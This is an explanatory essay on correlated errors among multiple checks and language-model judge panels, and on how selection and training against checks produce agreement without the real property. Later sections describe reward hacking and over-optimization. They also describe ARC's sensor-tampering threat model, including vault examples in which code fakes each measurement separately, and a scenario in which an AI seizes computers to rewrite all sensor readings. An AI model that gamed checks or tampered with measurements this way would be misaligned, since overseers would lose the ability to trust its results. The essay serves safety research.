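A covariance can be negative. Suppose a new kind of check passes only 1% of the systems with subtle defects but 11% of the others. Its average false-pass rate is still 10%. Used with one of the old checks, it lets through

0.1 × 0.55 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.11 = 0.55%

of the bad systems, which is better than the 1% for independent checks. Independence is therefore not the best that one can hope for. Checks that are strong where others are weak do better, which fits Schupbach's advice to choose a check for the rival explanation it can eliminate.

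An answer key has to be large enough to contain some joint failures. The three checks with a tenth of their false passes from a common cause together pass 1.07% of bad systems. If the key contains 30 bad systems, there is a 72% chance that none of them passes all three checks, and the common cause may go unnoticed. The key needs about 280 bad systems for a 95% chance that at least one passes all three. For the most critical software, the number of test runs needed is impractical. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 runs would, if independent, fail together once in ten billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at such levels of reliability.

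### Language models and their common mistakes

Cost used to limit N-version programming, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) points out that language models have made programs so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again. Developers also use language models to judge other models' output, and often poll several judges. Both uses raise Knight and Leveson's question of whether separate versions, or here separate judges, make errors independently.

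*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they did so about 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers adjusted for such similarities. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

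Overall agreement would be a poor measure of this. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

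Their measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to each option, not only its final choice. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

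Shared errors also bias models that judge other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers as the key for the rest. Weaker models got inflated scores because wrong answers they shared with the judge counted as right.

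### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians have a simple way to express how much a panel loses through shared errors. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the average of their errors is about as variable as it would be for

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The limit resembles the floor that a common cause sets on the false-pass rate.

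Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli scored the answers against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% expected under independence. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. The three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, so choosing judges from different companies would not have helped much.

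Kohli also grouped items by how much the human annotators disagreed about them, to test whether difficulty explained the judges' shared errors. With three groups, difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. This suggests that the items language models misjudge are mostly not the ones people disagree about. It does not refute Eckhardt and Lee, because their θ is difficulty for the judges themselves.

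*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared weaker and stronger judges. The main panel had five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. A second panel had three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). The leading models were right on 91–93% of items, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions, found less correlation between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53).

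| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful, and a higher number does not make a panel more accurate. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members, while Kohli's did no better than its best member on one dataset and clearly worse on two others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90% for the best single model, because models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong option. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of a panel of six leading models from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five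 weak models that made different errors. The larger panel was right on 91.5% of items, but a panel of just the three leading models from different companies was right on 93.3%.

An average correlation can also hide which judges share errors. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation could fall while the majority's decisions got worse. Looking at which judges fail together, and on which cases, is safer than relying on the average alone.

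Some of the correlation among the best judges may come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that judges choose between two responses, each errs independently on 5% of items, and the key is wrong on 3%. Each judge will appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.33, because a mistake in the key usually makes all of them appear wrong on the same item. Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the small models. But those judges were already wrong on more than a third of items, so the result is weak evidence about judges that make few errors.

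Kohli avoided the newer version of the benchmark that Hossain and colleagues used, because language models had supplied some of its answers. An answer key written partly by models could also hide errors that the judges share with those models. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the three leading judges matched the key only 71% of the time, and their disagreements with it correlated at 0.60. The judges may share a mistake or a reasonable disagreement with the people who labelled the data.

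### Estimating error rates without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers, with patients' medical records as its example. The method is a form of latent-class estimation, which treats the true answer as an unobserved class that each item belongs to. One can start by taking the majority verdict on each item as correct and estimating every observer's error rates from that. Those rates then give a better guess at the true answers, because accurate observers now count for more. The error rates are estimated again from the new guess, and the two steps repeat until the results settle.

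In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that doctors can estimate the error rates of two medical tests by using both on two populations, if the disease is more common in one than the other. The six unknowns are the two error rates of each test and the frequency of the disease in each population. The test results provide six independent proportions, three from each population. The calculation assumes that the tests have the same error rates in both populations and are conditionally independent, given whether the patient has the disease.

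Three checks show most simply how this can work. Suppose that check i gives the wrong verdict with probability e_i, whether the item is good or bad, and that the checks are conditionally independent. Two checks agree if both are right or both are wrong, and disagree if exactly one is wrong. Let a_ij be the share of items on which checks i and j agree minus the share on which they disagree:

a_ij = [(1 − e_i)(1 − e_j) + e_i e_j] − [e_i(1 − e_j) + e_j(1 − e_i)]

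a_ij = (1 − 2e_i)(1 − 2e_j)

Anyone can calculate a_ij from the verdicts without knowing the truth. Multiplying the figures for the two pairs that include check 1, and dividing by the figure for the pair that does not, leaves only check 1's error:

(1 − 2e_1)² = a_12 × a_13 / a_23

If the errors are 10%, 20% and 30%, the factors (1 − 2e) are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The three pairs then have a_12 = 0.48, a_13 = 0.32 and a_23 = 0.24, and

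(1 − 2e_1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so 1 − 2e_1 is 0.8 and e_1 is 10%, as it should be. The same calculation recovers the other two errors. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the first check wrong 90% of the time and the others wrong 80% and 70% of the time. Verdicts that are all reversed agree with each other just as often, so one has to assume that the checks are better than chance.

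### When all three checks are fooled

Now suppose that something fools all three checks together on 20% of the items, and that they behave as before on the other 80%. The first check's true error becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. On the items that fool them, the checks always agree, so each agreement figure rises:

a_12 = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.584

a_13 = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.456

a_23 = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.392

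The formula now gives (1 − 2e_1)² = 0.584 × 0.456 / 0.392 = 0.68, and an estimated error of about 9%.

| Check | Error before | True error with the shared mistake | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28% | 9% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 44% | 22% |

The shared mistake makes every check much worse but raises the check's estimated accuracy. More data would not help, because these figures already assume an unlimited number of items.

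Agreement data alone cannot show whether checks agree because they are right or because they share an error. If the verdicts were the same but the 20% were easy items that all three checks got right, the agreement figures would not change, since they depend only on the verdicts. The true error rates, however, would be 8%, 16% and 24%, close to the estimates.

A fourth check gives some warning. With three checks, the three agreement figures determine the three error rates exactly, leaving nothing to test. Four checks give six figures for four unknowns, and if the checks are conditionally independent, a_12 × a_34 should equal a_14 × a_23. If the fourth check errs on 10% of ordinary items and is fooled by the same trick as the rest, the two products are 0.266 and 0.279. A large enough sample would reveal that difference, much as a high Birge ratio reveals that some measurements do not fit together.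 The difference would be the same if all four checks got the 20% right, so the test can show that the checks are not independent, but not whether they share mistakes or successes.

### AI judges without labels

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove the general result for panels of language models. Suppose several models label posts as toxic or harmless, and a researcher wants to know what share is really toxic. If the models' errors may depend on one another in any way, their votes are compatible with any share from 0% to 100%, because the models might vote in the same pattern whether or not a post is toxic. Assuming that toxic posts get at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones does not narrow this range, since the two could get equally many.

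Any method that gets a narrower answer from the votes must therefore assume something more. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) examines several scores for how reliable a panel's verdict on an item is. One of them, vote entropy, measures how evenly the votes split, so it is zero for any unanimous panel, right or wrong. Another uses Dawid and Skene's model, which assumes conditional independence. In Kohli's experiment, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items in one dataset, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote, but it did slightly better than the majority vote on another dataset.

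Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the assumption of conditional independence. They prove that a method based on it can keep making a constant share of errors however many judges vote, even if every judge is better than chance. This happens because nearly all the judges sometimes choose the same wrong answer, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. Their alternative models a separate tendency to agree for each pair of judges, and it outperformed the older methods on three real datasets with six judges. It is an improvement when the dependence between judges takes roughly that form, but that form is still an assumption, and the votes cannot rule out shared mistakes that the model doesn't capture.

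### What a few trusted answers can do

Chen and colleagues show that outside information about the panel's accuracy does narrow the range. Suppose the panel flags 30% of posts, and a hand-checked sample establishes that it flags at least 80% of toxic posts and at most 10% of harmless ones. Then

highest possible share of toxic posts = 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5%

lowest possible share = (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 22%

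These limits hold however the judges depend on each other, provided the hand-checked posts are representative of the rest. Recording which model gave which verdict, instead of only counting votes, can narrow the range further. In an application with three models, it roughly halved the width.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a small set of expert labels with a much larger set of verdicts from an AI judge. The expert labels help researchers estimate how often the judge misses failures and raises false alarms, so that they can correct its verdicts on everything else. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small trusted set, and used 100 labelled examples at a time to choose how to combine their judges' votes. On eight outside datasets of factual claims, the procedure chose a plain majority vote every time. Allowing for shared errors may therefore change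 how much confidence the verdicts deserve without changing the verdicts themselves.

It also matters which items the experts label. Shared errors are among the cases on which the checks agree, but people naturally send experts the cases on which they disagree. In the running example with a common cause, about 83 of 1,000 systems pass all three checks, and nearly 10 of those are bad. An expert who examined 30 of the unanimous passes would have a 98% chance of finding at least one bad system, and would find three or four on average. If the checks were independent, the expert would most likely find none. This test takes far less work than collecting 280 systems already known to be bad, but it works only if the expert does not make the same mistake as the checks.

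## How selection and search produce agreement without the property

By examining a sample of systems that passed every check, an expert can estimate how often the checks are wrong about systems like those. The estimate applies to later systems only if they are produced in the same way. Once developers select or train systems to pass the checks, the kinds of systems being checked change, and the old error rates may no longer apply.

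### The optimizer as a common cause

The argument from coincidence assumes that little except the truth would make different methods agree. Wimsatt remarks, for example, that an illusion affecting all the senses consistently would be rare. An optimizing agent rewarded for passing every check undermines this assumption by making agreement probable whether or not the property is there. The agent is then a common cause of all the verdicts, even if the checks share no equipment, assumptions or blind spots.

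The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, has studied this problem for years. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that sensor readings normally cohere because they reflect one coherent world, whereas the readings from a convincing fiction cohere because somebody designed it to be coherent.

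*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes small examples of this in code. In one set, a Python list represents a vault that initially contains a diamond. After some code has acted on the vault, three measurements check for the diamond: the greatest shine of any object inside, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed list of contents includes a diamond. In one example, the code removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. It also replaces the shine function with one that always returns a diamond's value, and the printed list with fixed text that mentions a diamond. All three measurements pass because the code fakes each one separately, even though they rely on different properties, much as Campbell advised.

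In 1981 Wimsatt conjectured that people can make any heuristic fail once they understand how it works. A heuristic is a procedure that takes little effort and usually gives the right answer but does not guarantee it. Its errors are systematic, so someone who knows the procedure can construct problems that it always gets wrong. Wimsatt also counts the procedures of robustness analysis as heuristics, so the conjecture covers triangulation. Wimsatt's own example of failure, the models of group selection, did not involve an opponent. An optimizer can make triangulation fail without understanding the checks, by trying many candidates and keeping the ones that pass.

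The engineers' model of common causes understates this danger. In that model, a false-pass rate of 10% means that the common cause can let through at most 10% of bad systems. But a rate measured on unoptimized systems does not limit how many bad optimized systems can pass. A later overview by one of ARC's researchers makes the same distinction between passive and optimized objects. Sampling is a safe way to learn about data from nature and users, because nothing has tuned those data to fool anyone. Training, however, has tuned a model's parameters to look good to people, and may have tuned them to fool people.

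### Drawing again and training on the result

Suppose a developer has a long list of training methods, one in ten of which produces a good system. The developer also has one check, which, as in the running example, passes 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones. The developer can use this check in two ways.

The developer can pick a method at random, train a system, apply the check at the end, and start again with another method if the system fails. The first system to pass is then a random draw from all the systems that would pass, so it has a 50% probability of being good. The developer needs five or six attempts on average, but the probability is the same if it takes fifty, because the attempts are independent.

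Alternatively, the developer can reward the system during training for passing the check. Suppose a small change would make any failing system pass without affecting whether it is good. Training will make that change. Every system now passes, and the probability that any one of them is good is still 10%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, although the check has not changed and would still be right 90% of the time on systems trained without it.

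The gap is much wider with three conditionally independent checks. About 7.4% of fresh candidates pass all three, so the developer needs 13 or 14 attempts on average, and the odds that the first to pass is good are 81:1. If the developer instead trains against all three, and small changes can again produce passes without affecting whether a system is good, the odds remain 1:9, so the second and third checks add nothing.

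The assumption about small changes is doing all the work here. Training can also repair a fault instead of hiding it, which is what developers hope for when they train a coding model on unit tests. Suppose that training makes all 1,000 candidates pass and turns a share r of the 900 bad ones into good ones. Then

odds that a system is good = (100 + 900r) : 900(1 − r)

If training repairs half of the bad systems, the odds that a system is good are about 1.2:1. Training would have to repair 98.6% of the bad systems to match the 81:1 odds from drawing fresh candidates. But drawing yields only 73 good systems for every 1,000 the developer trains, while training that repairs half of the bad ones yields 550, mixed with 450 bad ones that get the same results on the checks. A developer who has another way to separate the good systems from the bad may reasonably prefer the second batch.

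Many real procedures lie between the two. If people choose the next training method based on how earlier ones scored, their draws are no longer independent, and the whole search begins to work like training.

### When training methods fail together

One could object that this comparison treats training methods as independent draws, when real methods share data, architectures and theories about what works. Because of this, many of them might succeed, or none might.

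Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the methods produce good systems or that none do. The overall chance that a given method produces a good system is still 10%. The developer draws until a system passes all three checks, but now a long run of failures is evidence that no method on the list works:

| Attempt on which a system first passes all three checks | Probability that it is good |
|---|---|
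| 1st | 99% |
| 10th | 97% |
| 30th | 60% |
| 50th | 6% |

If none of the methods works, one candidate in a thousand will still pass by luck, and a developer who keeps drawing will eventually find one. Averaged over both possibilities, this developer ends up with a good system only about half the time, compared with almost 99% in the simple case. The number of draws therefore matters unless the developer knows what share of the candidates is good.

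Limiting the number of attempts removes most of this problem. If the developer decides beforehand to stop after 20, a system that passes within the limit has about a 97% chance of being good. If none passes, there is a 96% chance that the list contains no working method, and the developer should look for better methods rather than keep drawing.

### How much of a high score is real

People often keep the candidate that scores highest on a check. This selects for errors as well as value, because a candidate can score high by being good or lucky.

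Let v be a candidate's real value, measured from the average of the pool. Each of k checks reports v plus an error s that all the checks share, plus a separate error of its own. The average score is

a = v + s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k) / k

Let V, S and E be the variances of the value, the shared error and each separate error, and let all of them be independent. Averaging divides the variance of the separate errors by k but leaves the shared error alone, so the variance of a is V + S + E/k. The covariance of v and a is V, since v is the only part of a that is related to v. If everything follows a normal distribution, the expected value of a candidate with average score a is a multiplied by the covariance over the variance:

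expected v = a × V / (V + S + E/k)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the version of this formula for a single check. The fraction is the share of a high average that is real. The table takes V = E = 1 and adds what happens when someone keeps the best of 100 candidates:

| Shared error S | Checks k | Share that is real | Average score of the winner | Real value of the winner |
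|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 4 | 80% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40% | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 57% | 3.3 | 1.9 |

A perfect measure would find a candidate worth 2.5. Four checks with no shared error recover most of that value. With a shared error of 0.5, adding checks can't raise the share of the winner's score that reflects the property above 1/1.5, or 67%, so even unlimited checks do worse than four with no shared error. The winner's score is highest where the measurement is worst, because the winner tends to have errors in its favor, and larger errors add more to its score.

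In this model, harder selection always produces a better winner, though the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes experiments that used reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a text, as proxies for a "gold" reward model that stood in for the people. As selection or training pushed the proxy's score up, however, the gold score rose at first and then fell. The paper suggests that the candidates had moved outside the range in which the proxy was reliable. For example, if longer answers are usually better, a proxy may reward length even in answers that are much too long.

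In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) define reward hacking as a case where a proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference system, but the correlation breaks down under optimization. A table of correlations like Campbell and Fiske's therefore describes only the candidates in its sample. A developer who then optimizes for the scores has to measure the correlations again on the resulting candidates.

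The same experiments suggest that training is not always worse than selection. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model towards higher-scoring behaviour, moves further from the original model than keeping the best of several answers does. Yet the two methods had fairly similar gold scores at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning showed a larger gap between proxy and gold scores early on, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

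### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, as with financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens when someone accepts only candidates whose scores exceed a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If the error in the score is independent of the value and its tail is light enough, the expected value of the accepted candidates grows without limit, provided that value itself has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail and value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected value eventually falls back to the average of the unselected pool. This happens because a very large sum of heavy-tailed quantities is usually due to one extreme quantity, so a very high score is mainly a sign of a very large error.

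A simple glitch has a similar effect. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand triggers a fault that gives it the maximum score, whatever its value. The other candidates have V = E = 1 and no shared error, and one check scores them all:

| Candidates | Expected real value of the top scorer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 |

The glitch hardly matters when there are ten candidates, but it almost always determines the winner when there are ten thousand. Somebody who tested the check on a few hundred candidates would probably conclude that it worked well. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that choosing the best of N candidates depends mostly on how the check behaves in about the top 1/N of scores. At N = 64, roughly half of the winners come from the top 1%, which has little influence on average accuracy. Therefore,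 no test on a finite pool can show that selection from a larger pool is safe.

Averaging several checks gives limited protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose four checks have independent errors, each with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x, so that a single check has an error above 10 for one candidate in a thousand. The average error is most likely to exceed 10 because one check is wrong by more than 40, which has a chance of about 4/40³, or one in 16,000. Averaging makes large errors 16 times rarer, but the tail keeps the same shape, so strong enough selection will still pick candidates with large errors. Using the lowest of the four scores is much safer, because all four errors would have to exceed 10, and the chance of that is one in a trillion. A glitch that raises all four scores at once would defeat both methods. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's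 law*, leave the best way of combining several proxies as an open problem.

Light tails are not a guarantee either. Gui and colleagues show that selection can do worse than a random choice even with normally distributed errors, if the errors vary most among candidates of low value. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out the case of right and wrong answers with normally distributed scores. If right answers have the higher mean score but wrong answers have the wider spread, drawing more answers helps at first and eventually hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

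n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)]

If the means are 1.5 apart and the spread is 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this is exp(4.5), or about 90 answers. A wider spread among wrong answers seems plausible, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right.

Kwa and colleagues' results on thresholds assume that error is independent of value, which they say is probably false in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption and construct an example in which the largest errors occur where value is lowest. In that example, optimizing the proxy drives value to its minimum, not just back to its average.

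The evidence so far on how often real checks behave like this is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, though one result on random text was ambiguous. In Gui and colleagues' tests on public pools of real answers, failures at the top of the score range were rare, all in code generation. But *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the more candidate actions a robot's controller chooses among, the more selection favours those with over-optimistic scores. Choosing at random among several high scorers instead of taking the top one gave only a modest improvement. These studies concern selection from a model's ordinary output, so they provide little evidence about a system that works out how to get a high score.

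### A blind spot shared by 560 checks

Adding checks can fail to help even when hundreds of them all agree. ARC's example is a test for prime numbers. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime, then aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number a. To test n, one picks a number a, called the base, and checks whether the remainders match. Base 2 shows that 15 is not prime, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2. Some composite (non-prime) numbers pass with one base, but most of them fail with a second, random base. Each base looks like a separate check, so agreement among many bases looks like excellent evidence that n is prime.

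The number 561 is composite, since it equals 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes the test for every base that shares no factor with it. Fermat's theorem also implies that if a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. So a² leaves 1 on division by 3, a¹⁰ leaves 1 on division by 11, and a¹⁶ leaves 1 on division by 17. It happens that

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

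Therefore a⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 on division by each of the three primes, and so also on division by 561. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder, so a passes the test. In ARC's form of the test, bases that share a factor with 561 also pass, because a⁵⁶¹ and a are then both divisible by that factor. The test therefore gives the same wrong answer, that 561 is prime, for all 560 bases from 1 to 560. Mathematicians call such composites Carmichael numbers.

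There are only 43 Carmichael numbers below one million, compared with 78,498 primes. If someone picks a number in this range at random and it passes for every base, the odds that it is prime are about 1,800 to 1.

Now suppose that someone searches for a number above 2 that passes for every base and is also the sum of two positive cubes. The first one is 1729, which equals 9³ + 10³. It also equals 7 × 13 × 19, and it is a Carmichael number. The search could not have found a prime, because

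a³ + b³ = (a + b)(a² − ab + b²)

and the only prime of this form is 2. The checks are exactly as accurate on random numbers as they were before, but a unanimous pass now guarantees that the number is composite. ARC's general point is that a search can end this way whenever the further property it requires is rare among primes and common among composites. An ambitious task may be like this for an AI system, if honest plans seldom achieve the result and plans that fake it are easier to find.

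Better tests, such as Miller–Rabin, catch Carmichael numbers. Mathematicians had no such test until the 1970s, and ARC worries that training might likewise produce something like the Fermat test when nobody has a better one. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat test for different reasons, and ARC had hoped to show that two sufficiently different mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently, perhaps by examining the inside of the model. The essay gives about a 20% chance that some precise version of this is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. According to the later overview, ARC has mostly set aside its work on detecting results that look good for the wrong reasons, and nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

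### Whether faking is harder than doing the task

Safety depends on which mechanism the search reaches first if we can't tell the mechanisms apart. Suppose one plan in 1,000 does the task. Three sensors measure the result, and faking each one takes a different trick, which one plan in 100 contains. If the tricks occur independently, one plan in a million fakes all three. If someone draws plans at random until all three sensors give good readings, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the chosen plan really does the task.

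Two changes can spoil this. If all three sensors write to the same log, and one plan in 10,000 alters the log, the odds fall to about 10:1, and connecting more sensors to that log does not improve them. If the task is also harder, so that only one plan in 100,000 accomplishes it, the odds with the same sensors fall to about 1:10. Checks with an excellent record on easy tasks can therefore be nearly worthless on hard ones, even if the sensors are just as hard to fake.

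The difficulty of fooling several checks depends on how many separate things a fake has to get right, which may be much smaller than the number of checks. In the vault examples from Roger and colleagues, some tampering plans need a different trick for each of the three measurements. Others replace the whole vault with a false one that has the right properties, which fools all three measurements with a single action.

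Sampling new plans favours whichever kind of plan is more common, while training favours whichever kind is easier to reach by small steps that each bring some reward. The way developers combine the checks can therefore matter as much as the checks themselves. Failed tampering tends to leave inconsistent readings, because it has changed one sensor and not another. A system rewarded only when all the checks pass gets nothing for such a partial fake, but a system rewarded separately for each check can learn the fakes one at a time. Requiring all the checks to pass has the drawback that a system gets no reward for doing half of the real task either.

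ARC considers using many redundant sensors, along with research and deliberate attacks to find out how they might fail. One argument for this is that a large deception would have to leave no trace in a world with so many records, which is hard to imagine. People could also use other AI systems to build the sensors and look for weaknesses. They could go through the recorded actions and observations and reject anything suspicious that an honest plan could have avoided, so they wouldn't need a sensor that settles by itself whether tampering has occurred. Many of the most worrying plans involve creating or recruiting another agent to do the tampering, and people can watch for that step.

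But every sensor reading ends up as data in a computer, so an AI system that took control of the computers could rewrite all the readings at once, however many sensors there were and however differently they worked. ARC's other objection is that the most capable systems might tamper with the sensors if they could, and only the defenders' greater physical power would prevent them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance. Improving the sensors after each discovered failure does not remove the danger, because the systems might work well for a long time and then fail abruptly once tampering became easier than doing what people wanted.

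The case for redundancy seems strongest when the sensors cannot all be controlled from one point and the task is well within the system's abilities. Both conditions are easier to judge for a patch to a small program than for a months-long plan, and the second becomes harder to meet as people give AI systems more ambitious work.

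## What happened when models were trained against several checks

Since 2023, researchers have trained language models against several imperfect checks at once and measured how much of the improvement was real. In most of these experiments the checks were also language models, which are cheap to run but, as the studies of judging panels found, prone to making the same mistakes as each other.

### Reward models and over-optimization

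In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and the scores imply how often people would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A leads by one point, it should win about 73% of comparisons. With a lead of three points it should win about 95%. The reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read, and training moves the language model towards answers with high scores. Developers usually also add a penalty for moving far from the starting model:

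training objective = average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for its answers have changed since the start, and β sets the penalty for each unit of change.

Over-optimization, in which a model's reward keeps rising while its answers get worse, does not show in the reward model's own score. Researchers detect it with a separate, better judge, often a "gold" reward model like the one in the previous section. The gold model's choices between answers serve as training data for the smaller reward models, and it later grades the trained model. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift all its scores equally, so it could not make them decline during training while the reward rises. A gold judge that became less accurate as the answers changed could cause such a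 decline, so they also looked for other signs of over-optimization.

### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced the single reward model with an ensemble of five. All five started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same 46,000 comparisons. They differed only in a random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean less a multiple of the variance. An invented example, which subtracts half the variance, shows how the three differ:

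| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 11 | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The minimum and the variance penalty both reject the answer that only one model overrates, but none of the three rules rejects the answer that all five overrate.

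When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30% higher than a single reward model achieved on average. The gain was about 75% when they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. With these noisy labels, using the plain mean still led to over-optimization, but using the other two rules did not.

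Over-optimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum or penalizing variance reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, and its final performance suffered. These are good results for such a simple change, but the experiment was a favourable test. The gold model both supplied the labels and graded the outcome, and the mislabelling was random, so it could not reproduce a bias that human raters share.

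### Why shared pretraining means shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used comparisons made by people and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They could then compare five reward models with separate pretraining to five that shared it.

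For the largest reward models, the researchers chose the best of many summaries and counted how often a still larger reward model scored it above the starting model's summary. With a single reward model, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, removing about a seventh of the losses, and an ensemble with separate pretraining raised it to 90%, removing about a third. How the researchers combined the ensemble's scores mattered less. Of the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation, the mean was usually at or near the top.

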